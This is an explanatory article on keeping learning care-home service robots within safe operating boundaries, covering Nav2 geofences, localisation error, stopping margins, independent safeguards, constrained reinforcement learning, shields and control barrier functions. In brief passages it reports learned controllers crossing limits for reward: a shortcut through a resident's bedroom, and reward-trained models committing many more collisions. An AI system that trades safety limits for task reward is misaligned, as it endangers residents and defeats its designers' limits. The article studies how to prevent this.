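# Keeping learning service robots within safe operating boundaries in care settings

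## Care robots and the limits placed on them

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production. In care homes and older people's homes, service robots carry trays, clean floors, guide visitors, prompt people to drink or exercise, and keep them company. Many move around on their own. Some also change their behaviour after installation, including the routes they take and the faces they recognise. This makes them more useful, but it also makes their behaviour harder to guarantee, because a robot that a home tested in January may act differently in June. Manufacturers and care providers therefore fix in advance where a robot may go, how fast and with how much force it may move, what it may do, and near whom. Together, these limits form its operating boundary.

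A delivery robot in a care home might be carrying trays down a corridor shortly before lunch when a resident with a walker comes towards it. Someone has left the stairwell door open, and a nurse who is late for another room tells the robot to leave the trays and fetch a medicine.

At the stairwell, the robot needs a limit on place. A geofence, which is a line on the robot's map, has to keep it off the top step, because a laser scanning level with the floor detects no obstacle there. Around the resident on the walker, the robot needs limits on speed and force. It has to slow down early, leave room for the walker's legs and not push if it touches her. The nurse's order is subject to the list of permitted actions, since the home may not want a robot handling medicines at all. Delivering medicine also requires limits on persons, meaning whom the robot may approach, follow, obey or hand things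 to. For a delivery, the robot has to work out which person is present (identification), while keeping clear of the walker only requires it to find that a person is present (detection).

In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, Liu, Vu and Liu (2026) limited where a companion robot could go and what it could do. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, interprets what a resident says, but it can only choose among five commands: follow, go to a zone, alert staff, retrieve an item, and stop. The software rejects any destination outside the map's seven named zones and has the robot ask a clarifying question instead. In 90 spoken trials in a simulated facility, the robot did the right thing 84 times, compared with 44 for a program that matched keywords.

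One test dialogue begins with "I feel dizzy" and moves to a request for heart medicine. Under the study's scoring, the correct response was to alert a nurse and then go for the medicine, both of which are permitted commands. But the language model's choice depends only on the words spoken, the robot's current mode and the map, not on who is speaking. Limiting the robot to a short list of actions keeps it from doing something bizarre, but doesn't establish whether this resident should have that medicine.

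### How the robot finds its way

Most indoor robots navigate in roughly the same way, which *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) clearly describes. The European project ran a robot, Henry, in the Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a large care facility in Vienna. The hardware has aged, but newer robots still navigate in a recognisably similar way.

Before the robot starts work, its engineers use a laser scanner in its base to measure distances to the walls, and software assembles the measurements into a map. The robot then needs localisation, a running estimate of its position on the map. Henry's software kept many candidate positions at once, compared the laser readings expected at each with the actual readings, and dropped the poor matches. Errors could still build up on a long trip, so the software reset the estimate whenever the robot docked at its charging station, whose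 position was stored. An error of half a metre in the estimate shifts any boundary drawn on the map by half a metre in the building.

Henry planned its movements at two scales. Engineers laid a network of points over its floor plan by hand, for instance one on either side of a door, and the robot travelled only along the connections between them. They also marked no-go zones that no route could cross. A local planner handled the next metre or two, choosing among the movements that the motors could manage and rejecting those that ended in an obstacle. Planners of this type often use a costmap, a grid over the map in which each cell's value shows how undesirable it is to drive there or whether it is forbidden. A chair raises the value of the cells it occupies only until somebody moves it, while a no-go zone remains in place.

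Henry detected people by combining its laser, which picks up legs at ankle height, with cameras that measure depth and colour. Liu and colleagues' robot uses a stereo camera on a motorised mount and fits a skeleton model to each person in view. Both methods work less well in care homes because walkers and wheelchairs hide part of the body and change how their users move.

### What it may learn after installation

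Henry's routes improved with use. Each time the robot travelled between two points of its network, the software logged whether it got through and how long it took. The software used these logs to estimate each connection's chance of success and likely duration at a given hour, and the planner favoured connections that were quick and seldom failed. Henry also served as an information screen for staff and residents, and it used records of when people touched the screen to forecast where and when they would do so again. It deliberately made some visits to places and at hours where the forecast was uncertain, to collect data it would otherwise lack. Daily interactions rose over the deployment, although Hawes and colleagues had no control group.

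Other robots learn about people. Lovot, a knee-high companion on wheels, recognises faces and adjusts its reactions to each person's expression and tone of voice, according to The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore*. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that go further. A feeding robot can change the angle of its spoon after a handful of corrections from the user. Over months, a robot can adjust when it gives reminders, how it moves through rooms, or the threshold at which it calls for help.

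*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which nurses, therapists, relatives and friends of older people will teach new household tasks to a pair of robot arms by guiding the arms through the movements. The teachers will have no background in robotics and will get no live feedback from experts. Augmented reality will let them watch a virtual arm perform the learned task before the real arm moves near anything breakable. The paper presents the study design and does not yet report results.

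Some kinds of robot learning are harder to keep within limits than others. Henry's software chose among connections that engineers had drawn, and no amount of logged experience could take it through a no-go zone. A robot that learns how close a resident likes it to come, or how sure it must be before it alerts a nurse, is adjusting its own limits. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list safe personalisation among the field's open problems, and call for cautious updates, human feedback and a way to return the robot to a stable earlier state when an adaptation does harm. A new skill is even harder to bound beforehand, because nobody set the limits with that movement in mind.

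### Care homes and private homes

The same review contrasts the two settings on several points, of which these bear most on an operating boundary:

| | Care home | Private home |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Usually on site, with scheduled rounds and a set path for escalating problems | No formal staff; family or visiting carers, often with long gaps between visits |
| Layout and clutter | Repeated room types, though furniture and equipment move | Different in every home and changing over time |
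| Technical support | Some in-house maintenance; trained staff can reset a device | Very little; remote help, or the household itself |
| Mobility aids | Many walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands in corridors and rooms | Less standard, unevenly spread, with storage places that change |

A robot in a care home has more to run into than one in a private home, but more people are around to notice when it does. When something pressed Henry's bumper, a hardware switch cut the drive and the robot asked whoever was nearby to push it clear. That is sensible in the reception of a Viennese care facility, but close to useless in a flat where the only person cannot stand unaided. If the robot halts across the bathroom door there, it may block it until the next visitor arrives.

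Stopping can cause problems in care homes too, because corridors have to stay passable for an evacuation. This restricts where a large robot can wait, turn or dock. Furniture moves, light changes through the day, and routines differ from shift to shift. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that perception software often fails in such settings without extensive adaptation, even if it does well on public datasets.

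### Residents with dementia

A more basic assumption does not hold for residents. *How to Manage the Safety of Service Robots Operating in Coexistence* (Thomessen, 2024) starts from the way engineers normally assess the risk of a robot at work. House rules, such as wearing protective clothing, provide some of the protection, and the robot's own safety functions provide some. Training covers part of the remaining risk. The assessment leaves out plainly unreasonable behaviour, such as climbing over a fence, which is the responsibility of the person who does it.

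Thomessen argues that in a nursing home, only the robot's own safety functions can protect residents. They wear no protective equipment, and those with dementia cannot reliably learn rules about a machine or be held responsible for what they do near it. The risk assessment therefore has to cover any behaviour. He considers cases in which a cane stands in a blind zone of the safety sensors, a resident leans on a parked robot just as it sets off, a resident is lying on the floor in its path, or somebody attacks it. In a fire, every robot in the building has to park immediately in a suitable place, because stopping on the spot could block the way out.

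Thomessen's most awkward case is a resident who does not expect the robot and may take fright and fall without being touched. If her bones are brittle, any fall can break a hip. A protective stop, the automatic halt that a sensor triggers before or at contact, does not help if the robot stops correctly a metre away but she has already lost her balance. A slower and more visible approach might help, or a route that avoids her altogether, but either would mean the robot does less of the work the home bought it to do. Thomessen accepts that trade-off. He concludes that some risk always remains unless someone parks the robot in a corner and shuts off its power, and he wants insurance to cover that risk.

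This is hard to reconcile with the review, in which Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues say that service robots for delivery or disinfection typically have little to do with patients and "pose minimal safety risks". Thomessen holds that certification for shops and restaurants does not by itself make a robot safe enough for a nursing home. Neither position is based on injury counts, and Thomessen is affiliated with a robotics company that helped pay for the work. Still, his reasoning seems stronger, because a delivery robot can startle a resident who is not interacting with it.

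### Robots in use in 2026

Sales figures give little information about care. The International Federation of Robotics' release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (30 September 2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics in all kinds of business. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers. The federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) describes robots for care at home as a tiny niche, with 536 registered sales in 2024.

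The most established machines do simple work. SoftBank Robotics America (2026) claims that nearly 100 senior-living communities in the United States use more than 100 of its floor-cleaning robots every day. In Beijing, an elder-care hub that opened in March has tried 43 robots, including a tray-delivery robot and several stationary machines, such as a pancake maker. Officials told The Straits Times (*‘You don’t feel so alone’*) that about ten had since gone back for changes after user feedback. The article does not specify the faults.

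Robots that adapt are mostly in trials and showcases. Lovot is part of a study with about 70 older people at four Singapore centres, planned to run for around six months from February 2026. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported in August that a wheeled humanoid at Shenzhen Nursing Home delivers items to residents' rooms and folds clothes. The home's vice president said in the report that its robots had improved markedly through experience on the job, but gave no measurements.

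The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a more closely specified case. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs a wheeled Stretch 4 robot in the New Hampshire apartment where Brian Marquis, who has dementia, lives with his wife Brenda. The robot uses its own sensors and others in the home to determine where it is and who is in the room. It follows a written care protocol and prompts Brian to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. Brenda can now leave him with the robot while she buys groceries, which is a real gain for her but means that the person best placed to notice a fault is away.

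### What different kinds of evidence can show

Engineering analysis like Thomessen's can show how harm might occur, and therefore where a limit has to act, but not how often harm occurs. A mathematical proof covers less but gives more certainty. It can establish that a controller, even a learned one, always keeps the robot within a stated safe region, as long as the sensors and motors behave as the proof assumes. Software tests check part of that assumption by counting how often a program misses a person, confuses two residents or accepts an order it should refuse. These counts apply only to the people and rooms tested. The ten volunteers who rated the robot for Liu and colleagues were between 20 and 30 years old.

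Contact tests measure how hard a robot strikes and how far it travels before it stops. These measurements are directly relevant to the risk of a robot hitting a resident who uses a walker, but not to the risk of a resident falling because the robot frightened them.

Only trials in real homes show how often a robot gets stuck, what it does next and who has to come and help, but they reveal little about rare injuries. If a robot works for 100 days without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as one injury every 33 days, at 95 per cent confidence, by a standard rule of thumb that assumes the days are independent and alike. This is a good reason to record near misses, false alarms and the time a robot needs to recover from a fault, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend, because these events are common enough to measure in a short trial. Accident reports and staff accounts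 can reveal harm and improvised fixes that no test anticipated, but they seldom record how many hours other robots ran without trouble.

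## Engineering analysis: how a geofence works and how it fails

An indoor geofence starts as a drawing on a map. Several programs then use that drawing to steer the robot around the restricted area, and each can fail differently. The steps are easiest to follow in Nav2, an open-source navigation system built on ROS 2, a common framework for programming robots. Nav2's public manuals explain how the software should behave, but not how often it behaves that way.

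### From a drawing to a detour

Nav2's tutorial *Navigating with Keepout Zones* begins with a copy of the robot's map. The installer opens the copy in an ordinary image editor, paints the forbidden areas black and saves the result as a mask. The software converts each pixel into a cell with a value from 0 to 100, based on how dark the pixel is. The robot must never enter a cell marked 100. It may cross cells marked 1 to 99, but the higher the value, the sooner the planner routes it out.

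By default, the software sorts a mask's pixels into free, occupied and unknown. A mid-grey area meant to discourage the robot from waiting outside a bedroom therefore counts as "unknown", and the installer has to choose another mode to get graded values. Each mask also has its own scale and origin, so a building with many identical rooms can reuse one drawing. If the installer enters the wrong origin, the zone ends up in the wrong part of the room.

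The installer can instead black out everything on the drawing except the lanes where the robot may drive. Nav2's developers had warehouses in mind, but the approach suits a care home because any area the installer forgets stays closed to the robot.

The software then adds the forbidden cells to the robot's two costmaps, a global one for planning the whole route and a local one for steering through the immediate surroundings. If the zones are only in the global costmap, the planner draws routes around them, but the robot can still cut across the corner of a zone as it swerves past a wheelchair. If they are only in the local costmap, the robot stays out, but its planned route may run straight through them. The developers recommend using both, except where a robot that clips the edge of a zone can quickly drive out again. That exception is reasonable beside a reception desk but not at the top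 of a staircase.

The fence also has to account for the robot's size. If a planner treats the robot as a point, half of its body can hang over the line. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* describes how the software widens the forbidden area around ordinary obstacles. The software forbids every cell closer to the obstacle than the robot's inscribed radius, the radius of the largest circle that fits inside its outline. Beyond that, it adds a penalty that falls off exponentially, by default up to 0.55 m from the obstacle. For a round robot with a radius of 0.30 m, only the first 0.30 m is forbidden. The planner can still route the robot's center through the other 0.25 m, where the default penalty drops to little more than a third of its initial value within 10 cm.

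Keep-out zones don't get this widening automatically. According to Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters*, some planners first check the cost only at the robot's centre, so unless the installer adds a separate widening layer, they keep the centre out of the zone but not the edges of the body. The example settings in the tutorial leave that layer out. If an installer copies them, uses one of these planners and draws the zone exactly along the top step, the robot can drive along the stairs with a wheel over the edge.

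Once the costmaps are ready, the planner searches the remaining cells for the route with the lowest total value. If the zones block every route, the robot cannot make the delivery.

### Speed zones and approved routes

A speed zone uses the same kind of mask, but Nav2 reads each value as a speed limit:

limit = mask value × multiplier + base

In the tutorial's example, the base is 100, the multiplier is −1 and the resulting limit is a percentage of the robot's top speed. An area painted 25 per cent grey therefore has a limit of 75 per cent. For a robot with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, a mask value of 63 gives a limit just under 0.3 m/s. A value of zero means no limit, so a gap in the drawing lets the robot travel at full speed.

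The software sends the speed limit as a message to the controller, the program that turns a route into wheel speeds. The installer must enter the same channel name for both the software and the controller, or the controller never receives the message. Keep-out zones usually belong in both costmaps, but speed zones must go in only one, because conflicting messages at a zone's border can make the robot jerk.

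Zones can also switch functions on and off. Nav2's developers demonstrated this on a hospital map, with a robot that stops sending out camera images when it enters a zone and resumes when it leaves. They suggest using such zones for privacy in bathrooms. But if the robot needs those images to detect a person on the floor, switching them off makes it less safe for the robot to drive there, and the home might do better to keep the robot out of bathrooms altogether.

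An installer can draw a graph of approved routes instead of marking forbidden areas. The graph is much like Henry's network of points and connections in Vienna. Nav2's *Route Server Tools* recommends such graphs for buildings with restricted areas. A connection can be one-way, have its own speed limit, and trigger an action such as opening a door or calling a lift. Other software can close a connection temporarily. The robot can also use its past travel times to plan later routes, as Henry did.

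How strictly the graph limits the robot depends on the set-up. Nav2's developers describe one in which the robot follows the lines closely, and another in which the planner uses the points only as intermediate goals and may leave the route to get around an obstacle. In the second set-up, the robot could cross an unapproved part of the floor to avoid a laundry trolley in the corridor, so keep-out zones are still needed.

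### How far the line must be from the stairs

The distance from the robot's centre to a hazard has to cover everything that can happen between the decision to stop and the moment the wheels stand still. Adding up the worst cases gives

d = r + e + vt + v²/(2a)

where r is the robot's radius, e is the error in its estimated position, v is its speed, t is its reaction time and a is its braking deceleration. The table works this out for a robot with a radius of 0.30 m, a position error of 0.15 m, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 m/s².

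| Part of the margin | At 0.8 m/s | At 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Radius, r | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Position error, e | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Travel before braking starts, vt | 0.24 m | 0.09 m |
| Braking distance, v²/(2a) | 0.32 m | 0.045 m |
| Total, d | 1.01 m | about 0.59 m |

At 0.8 m/s, the software must keep the robot's centre at least 1.01 m from the top step. The installer must mark 1.01 m of the landing as off-limits if the planner only keeps the robot's centre out of the zone, or 0.71 m if a widening layer accounts for the robot's radius.

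These distances are large for a corridor. Suppose a staircase opens off one side, and the robot needs another 0.45 m at the opposite wall for its radius and position error. It then needs a corridor 1.46 m wide to pass the stairs at 0.8 m/s, but only about 1.04 m at 0.3 m/s. In a corridor 1.2 m wide, it can pass only if it slows down.

The fence then works only if the robot obeys the speed limit. If the message doesn't reach the controller and the robot crosses a line drawn for 0.3 m/s at 0.8 m/s, heading for the step, it stops with its front edge more than 25 cm over the stairs, even if its position estimate is perfect. If the robot can brake only half as hard, because the floor is wet or the manufacturer limited braking to avoid spills, the margin needed at 0.8 m/s grows to 1.33 m.

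### When the position estimate is wrong

The 0.15 m allowance for position error is realistic much of the time. *A comparative study on the accuracy & repeatability of mobile robotic platforms* (2026) measured three industrial machines at rest and found median errors of 8 to 34 mm, with a worst case of 90 mm. Conditions are harder in a hospital. *ORB* (2025) reports that an operating-room robot running on Nav2 frequently had errors of around 10 cm, which is still within the allowance.

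Position errors can be much larger in corridors. A laser can measure the distance to both side walls, but if the walls are long and plain, the readings look the same all the way along. In a corridor test in *osmAG-Nav* (2026), one localisation method had a peak error of about 2.17 m. An improved version cut the peak to 0.33 m, still more than twice the allowance. If the staircase is at the end of the corridor, the error lies in the most dangerous direction, towards the step.

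Even an error of half a metre would make the fence in the example fail. The software would start to stop the robot at an estimated 1.01 m from the step, when the true distance was 0.51 m. The robot needs 0.56 m to stop, so its centre would end up 5 cm past the edge. Driving more slowly helps if the installer leaves the line where it is. At 0.3 m/s, with the line 1.01 m from the step, the position error can exceed 0.57 m before any part of the robot reaches the edge. If the installer moves the line closer to match the lower speed, the margin still includes only 0.15 m for position error.

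An average error is therefore a poor measure of safety at the stairs. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey of positioning for vehicles, describes how aviation deals with rare large errors. Engineers set an alert limit, the largest error the task can tolerate, and a protection level, a margin chosen to keep the risk of a larger undetected error acceptably low. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system should not rely on the position. *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions* (2023) uses the term "hazardously misleading information" for a dangerously wrong position that no fault detector has caught. A care robot with an alert limit of 0.15 m would slow down or halt whenever its protection level exceeded that limit, which might happen often in a plain corridor.

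People can also move the robot. In *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026) picked up a small robot and put it down at ten places in each of three settings. They compared their own method with AMCL, a program commonly used with Nav2 that works much like Henry's localisation software. AMCL recovered the robot's position in seven of ten cases in a 20 m² laboratory, two of ten in a 70 m² apartment and none of ten on a 600 m² floor. When it succeeded, it took about a minute on average. The new method succeeded every time and averaged under 16 seconds in each setting.

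Ten placements per setting is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own invention. But in one way the test was easier for AMCL than a care home would be, because they started its search as soon as they put the robot down, which a nurse moving a robot out of her way won't do. The robot also moved slowly forward during the search to tell similar-looking places apart, which is dangerous if one of those places is a landing.

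AMCL's estimate of the robot's heading can also be wrong. In normal driving on the large floor, it was off by an average of 0.43 radians, or about 25 degrees. With that error, a robot meant to drive parallel to a stair edge could drift more than 40 cm towards it for every metre it travels. The margin formula has no term for heading, so the engineer has to include this drift in e.

If someone pushes the robot over the line and the software registers its new position, the robot is inside the forbidden zone. Nav2 has an optional setting, off by default, that replaces the ban with a very high penalty while the robot is inside, so that it can plan a way out and favors leaving quickly. This makes sense in a doorway that the robot should leave clear. At the top of the stairs, it would be safer to keep the wheels still and call for help, because a small position error could send the robot down the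 steps.

A robot that takes a lift can end up using the wrong floor's map. Nav2's route graphs can treat a lift as a link between points on different floors. If a resident on the second floor calls the lift while the robot is riding to the third, the robot may drive out on the second floor with the third-floor map and fences loaded. Care homes often have similar layouts on each floor, so the laser readings may fit the wrong map well. Even Bilevich and colleagues' method can't distinguish places that look identical to its sensors. A printed marker opposite each lift door could identify the floor, and *ORB* already uses markers to correct its robot's position.

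### Glass, furniture and old maps

Robots often use the same laser for localisation and obstacle avoidance. Its beam can pass through glass, leaving the barrier off the map. A laser can detect glass from its reflections, but only reliably at close range and nearly head-on, according to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026). A robot approaching a glass door at an angle may therefore plan a route through it.

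*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined laser and camera data to add the missing panes to the map. The method recovered 85 per cent of the glass over 2.1 km of driving in nine building-scale scenes. The study also measured how much open floor the method blocked by mistake, because a misplaced pane can close a corridor to the robot. A care home cannot ignore the remaining 15 per cent of the glass. An installer can paint a keep-out line along a fixed window, but a sliding glass door needs a sensor that detects whether it is open.

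A laser scanning at ankle height can detect a table's legs but miss its top, which the robot's upper body then hits. Furniture also causes trouble when staff rearrange a lounge, because fewer of the robot's readings then match its map. Bilevich and colleagues placed laser scanners in their laboratory for a month and in a kitchenette for a week, and estimated from the data that roughly 75 to 83 per cent of a robot's readings would still match the mapped surroundings, depending on the room and the distance from the walls. Their method tolerates these mismatches, but they accept that a robot surrounded by many moving obstacles can lose its position for a while, and a care home lounge before lunch might be that crowded.

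A map can also become outdated in ways the robot cannot detect. If builders take down a partition in front of a staircase, the robot may find a passage that the keep-out mask doesn't cover. Making a new map doesn't necessarily solve this, because the mask is a separate file. If the new map starts from a different origin, the old zones no longer line up with the building. Each time the map changes, somebody should drive the robot slowly towards every dangerous edge and check where it stops.

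### Between the planner and the motors

A keep-out zone affects which route the planner chooses, but it does not directly control the motors. If the controller freezes after sending a command, or a technician drives the robot with a joystick, the robot can enter the zone even though the costmap is correct.

Nav2 includes a separate program, the Collision Monitor, that checks each speed command before it reaches the motors. It uses sensor data directly, bypassing the costmaps and the planner. The installer defines areas around the robot and sets what happens when enough sensor points fall inside one. The robot can stop, slow down, or adjust its speed to stay at least a chosen number of seconds from a collision. The areas can also grow as the robot speeds up. Processing a laser scan of 360 points takes about 5 milliseconds, a small part of the 0.3-second reaction time in the example. The robot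 spends most of the remaining time waiting for the next scan and for the motors to respond.

This helps when a resident steps out of a doorway, but not at a staircase, because the program reacts to points where the sensors detect something, and a laser that scans horizontally detects nothing at the top step. The program also bypasses the costmap, so it doesn't enforce the keep-out zone. It can fail to detect glass for the same reason that the mapping does. It runs on an ordinary processor, and its developers state that it doesn't provide hard real-time safety certification. A safety-rated device has to meet a stated limit on the probability of dangerous failure.

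### Safeguards that do not need the map

Engineers therefore add safeguards that still work when the robot's position is wrong.

| Safeguard | What it does | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop sensor | Measures the distance to the floor just ahead of the wheels and cuts the drive if the floor falls away | Too much speed, or dirt on the sensor |
| Safety-rated scanner | Stops the robot when an object enters a protected area around it | Stairs, glass, and objects above or below the scanning plane |
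| Gate or raised sill | Physically blocks the robot | Somebody leaves the gate open |
| Door interlock | Stops the robot nearby when a switch shows that the stairwell door is open | A lost signal, unless the robot also stops when the signal disappears |

A drop sensor is the most direct protection at a stair edge, but it gives very little warning. Suppose the sensor checks the floor 10 cm ahead of the front wheels and cuts the drive within 0.05 seconds. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² can then stop in time from speeds of up to 0.4 m/s. At 0.8 m/s, it needs 36 cm to stop and would go over the edge.

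A speed zone around the stairs slows the robot only if its position estimate is right. One localisation error can therefore make both the geofence and the drop sensor ineffective. To keep the two safeguards independent, the manufacturer has to limit the robot to 0.4 m/s everywhere or fit a sensor that detects drops from further away.

The same problem affects any calculation that multiplies failure rates. If a fence and a drop sensor each fail on one approach in 1,000, both fail on one approach in a million only if their failures are independent. A physical gate is more clearly independent of the robot's software, but it obstructs residents and staff. A raised sill can trip someone with a walker, and a locked gate slows an evacuation. An interlock avoids these problems if it acts only on the robot and leaves the door free to open.

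Each safeguard also produces its own false alarms. An infrared drop sensor can register a dark carpet as a hole, and a reflection can make a scanner report an object that isn't there. If four safeguards each cause one unnecessary stop every 40 working hours, the robot stops unnecessarily every ten hours on average.

### When stopping blocks the way out

Most of those stops will happen in corridors, where a delivery robot spends much of its time. Nav2's default widening makes these stops more obstructive. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, it adds a penalty to positions within 0.55 m of each wall, which leaves a strip 0.40 m wide down the middle where the penalty is lowest. A robot 0.60 m wide that stops with its centre on this strip leaves at most 0.65 m on either side, which is too narrow for a wheelchair 0.7 m wide. If it stopped against the wall, it would leave 0.90 m.

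In a fire, this could put more people at risk than the hazard that triggered the stop. Parking out of the way at once, as Thomessen requires, is sensible, but it conflicts with a protective stop. No single priority rule works in every situation. A robot that has halted because of a doubtful scanner reading could move slowly to the wall if its other sensors show that the way is clear, but one whose drop sensor no longer detects the floor must stay where it is.

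Planning can make the conflict rarer. The installer can mark parking bays on the route graph, placing them close together in narrow corridors, and have the robot enter a stretch only if the next bay is free. The home can keep robots out of the main escape routes at night, when fewer staff are available to move them. The robot also needs a brake release that a carer can find and use without training. The brakes should lock again as soon as the carer lets go, because free wheels are dangerous on a ramp or when a resident leans on the robot.

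A carer who pushes the robot aside in a blocked corridor may also leave it with a wrong position estimate. The robot should confirm its position, for example from a marker on the wall, before it drives itself again. Otherwise, the error could shift every fence from its intended place on the next trip.

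## Mathematical guarantees: keeping learned behaviour inside fixed limits

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. A program scores the results of its actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Sometimes crossing a limit raises the score. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a delivery and loses 0.01 points for each second it takes. A short cut through a resident's bedroom that saves 20 seconds then raises its score by 0.2 points. If the designer deducts 0.1 points for entering the bedroom, the robot still scores higher by taking the short cut. If the designer deducts 5 points, the robot keeps out, but it may also learn to avoid the corridor outside, where a small steering error could take it into the bedroom.

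*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured safety violations in simulated houses by robots running vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Hitting furniture counts as a violation, and a robot that keeps pushing against a door adds another at every time step. A model trained only to imitate demonstrations found and picked up a named object in 14 per cent of runs, with about 14 violations per run. A model trained on task reward succeeded in 60.5 per cent of runs, with about 43 violations per run. Part of the increase may be because a robot that gets further into the task has more chances to hit things. But when the researchers set tasks that no model could complete, the reward-trained model still averaged about 72 violations, against 15 for the model trained only on demonstrations.

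Trial and error with a real robot is also dangerous, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes, so researchers do much of it in simulation. If a robot keeps learning in the care home, its first update replaces the controller that the inspectors tested.

### A budget for violations

One remedy is to change the training. Zhang and colleagues used constrained reinforcement learning, which gives violations their own budget. The training looks for the controller with the highest expected reward among those whose expected violations stay below a limit, b. In practice, it maximises

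reward − λ × violations

and keeps adjusting λ. While violations exceed b, λ rises and safety counts for more. When they drop below b, λ falls again. The researchers set b at 20 per cent of the violations that reward-only training produced, or about 2.3 per run for the task of finding an object.

Across three simulated tasks, this cut total violations by 83.58 per cent compared with reward-only training, and success rates rose slightly. Fixed deductions did worse, with 18 violations per run and 45 per cent success on the fetching task, against 8 violations and 64 per cent with the budget. The budget also made the worst runs much milder. But violations on the fetching task rose by about 70 per cent when the researchers changed the colours in the simulated houses, which is worrying because care homes may repaint their corridors. On hardware, they showed a video of a two-armed robot doing one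 pick-up task and gave no failure rate.

A budget of 2.3 violations per run still permits violations, and because it limits only the average, one very bad run can be offset by many good ones. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises such training for leaving residual violations. It instead trains the model to recover when it gets close to an unsafe state, and reports violation costs 57 per cent lower on average than SafeVLA's. This still doesn't guarantee that the next command is safe. For a guarantee, engineers have to restrict or check each command before it reaches the motors, which they can do in four main ways.

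### Choosing among approved actions

The most restrictive design lets the robot learn only which approved action to choose. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this action masking. A function identifies which actions are provably safe in the robot's current state, and the controller can pick only from those. A badly trained controller may still choose a poor action, but only from the safe ones. Henry's route learning in Vienna was similarly limited.

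The approved set has to change with the situation, because driving forward half a metre is safe in the middle of a lounge but not at the top of the stairs. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) contains rules of this kind. One robot works in a 16 m outdoor area. When it is within 2 m of the boundary, the rules forbid whichever movement would take it further out, given the way it is facing. An indoor robot has 11 laser rays spread over the half-circle in front of it, and the rules forbid certain movements when particular rays measure a distance of less than 0.2 m.

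Even if a proof covers every possible combination of those 11 readings, the robot can still hit a cane. If the rays are evenly spaced, they are 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 cm at a distance of 0.2 m, wide enough for a cane 2 cm thick to fit between two rays. The proof concerns what the controller does with its readings, so it holds even if the readings leave out something in the corridor.

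Ruling out dangerous actions also helps only if a safe one remains. In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written directions, the navigation model's own candidate moves rarely included a safe alternative. The researchers therefore added a guard that blocks a forward step when it predicts a collision, makes an escape movement and then returns control to the model. This removed most of the steps that ended in a collision.

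### Shields that look ahead

An action may cause no immediate harm but leave the robot unable to avoid harm a moment later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that blocks such actions. Engineers first model the robot and its surroundings as a set of states and mark the forbidden ones. A program then marks every state from which the surroundings could force the robot into a marked state whatever the robot did, and repeats this until it finds no more. In the remaining states, the robot has a strategy that keeps it safe whatever its surroundings do, which is how *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state. As the robot operates, the shield either limits the controller to actions that lead to safe states or replaces an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it.

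In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor that is divided into cells and leads to a staircase. It can move up to three cells per time step and change its speed by only one cell per step. The robot is five cells from the edge, moving at two cells per step, when the controller commands a speed of three. That move would leave it on permitted floor, two cells from the edge. But on the next step it could slow only to two, which would take it to the edge, so the shield blocks the command. If the robot stays at two, it ends up three cells from the edge and can still stop two cells away.

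Residents are harder to model than stairs. If the engineers assume that a resident never walks faster than 1 m/s or turns suddenly, the robot can pass her, but the guarantee no longer holds if she stumbles towards it. If they assume that she may do anything, as Thomessen thinks a nursing home requires, no state near her is safe, because she could walk into the robot even when it is standing still. The robot then cannot share a corridor with her. The engineers could guarantee less, for instance that the robot will have stopped before any contact, but a collision with a stationary robot can still make a frail person fall.

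### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can trim a command, such as a speed, instead of rejecting it. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive inside the permitted area and zero at its boundary. In the simplest version, the filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. If h is the distance to a fence and the robot drives straight towards it at speed v, the rule becomes

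v ≤ αh

Suppose the fence is 0.5 m away and α is 1 per second. If the learned controller requests 0.8 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s. At 0.25 m from the fence, the limit is 0.25 m/s. The robot keeps slowing as it gets closer and, in theory, never reaches the fence. If its position estimate could be wrong by 0.15 m, a fence estimated to be 0.5 m away might be only 0.35 m away, so the filter has to cut the 0.8 m/s request to 0.35 m/s.

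The filter changes each command as little as possible. For a robot that can move in several directions, a computer searches at every step for the command that obeys the rule and is closest to the one requested. A robot travelling at 0.8 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees to the fence approaches it at 0.4 m/s, so at a distance of 0.5 m the filter does not change the command.

This example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which real robots can't do. With the 0.3-second reaction time and 1 m/s² braking from the staircase calculation, a robot moving at 0.8 m/s needs 0.56 m to stop. If the filter first acts 0.5 m from the fence, the robot stops 6 cm past it, even though the filter issued the correct command.

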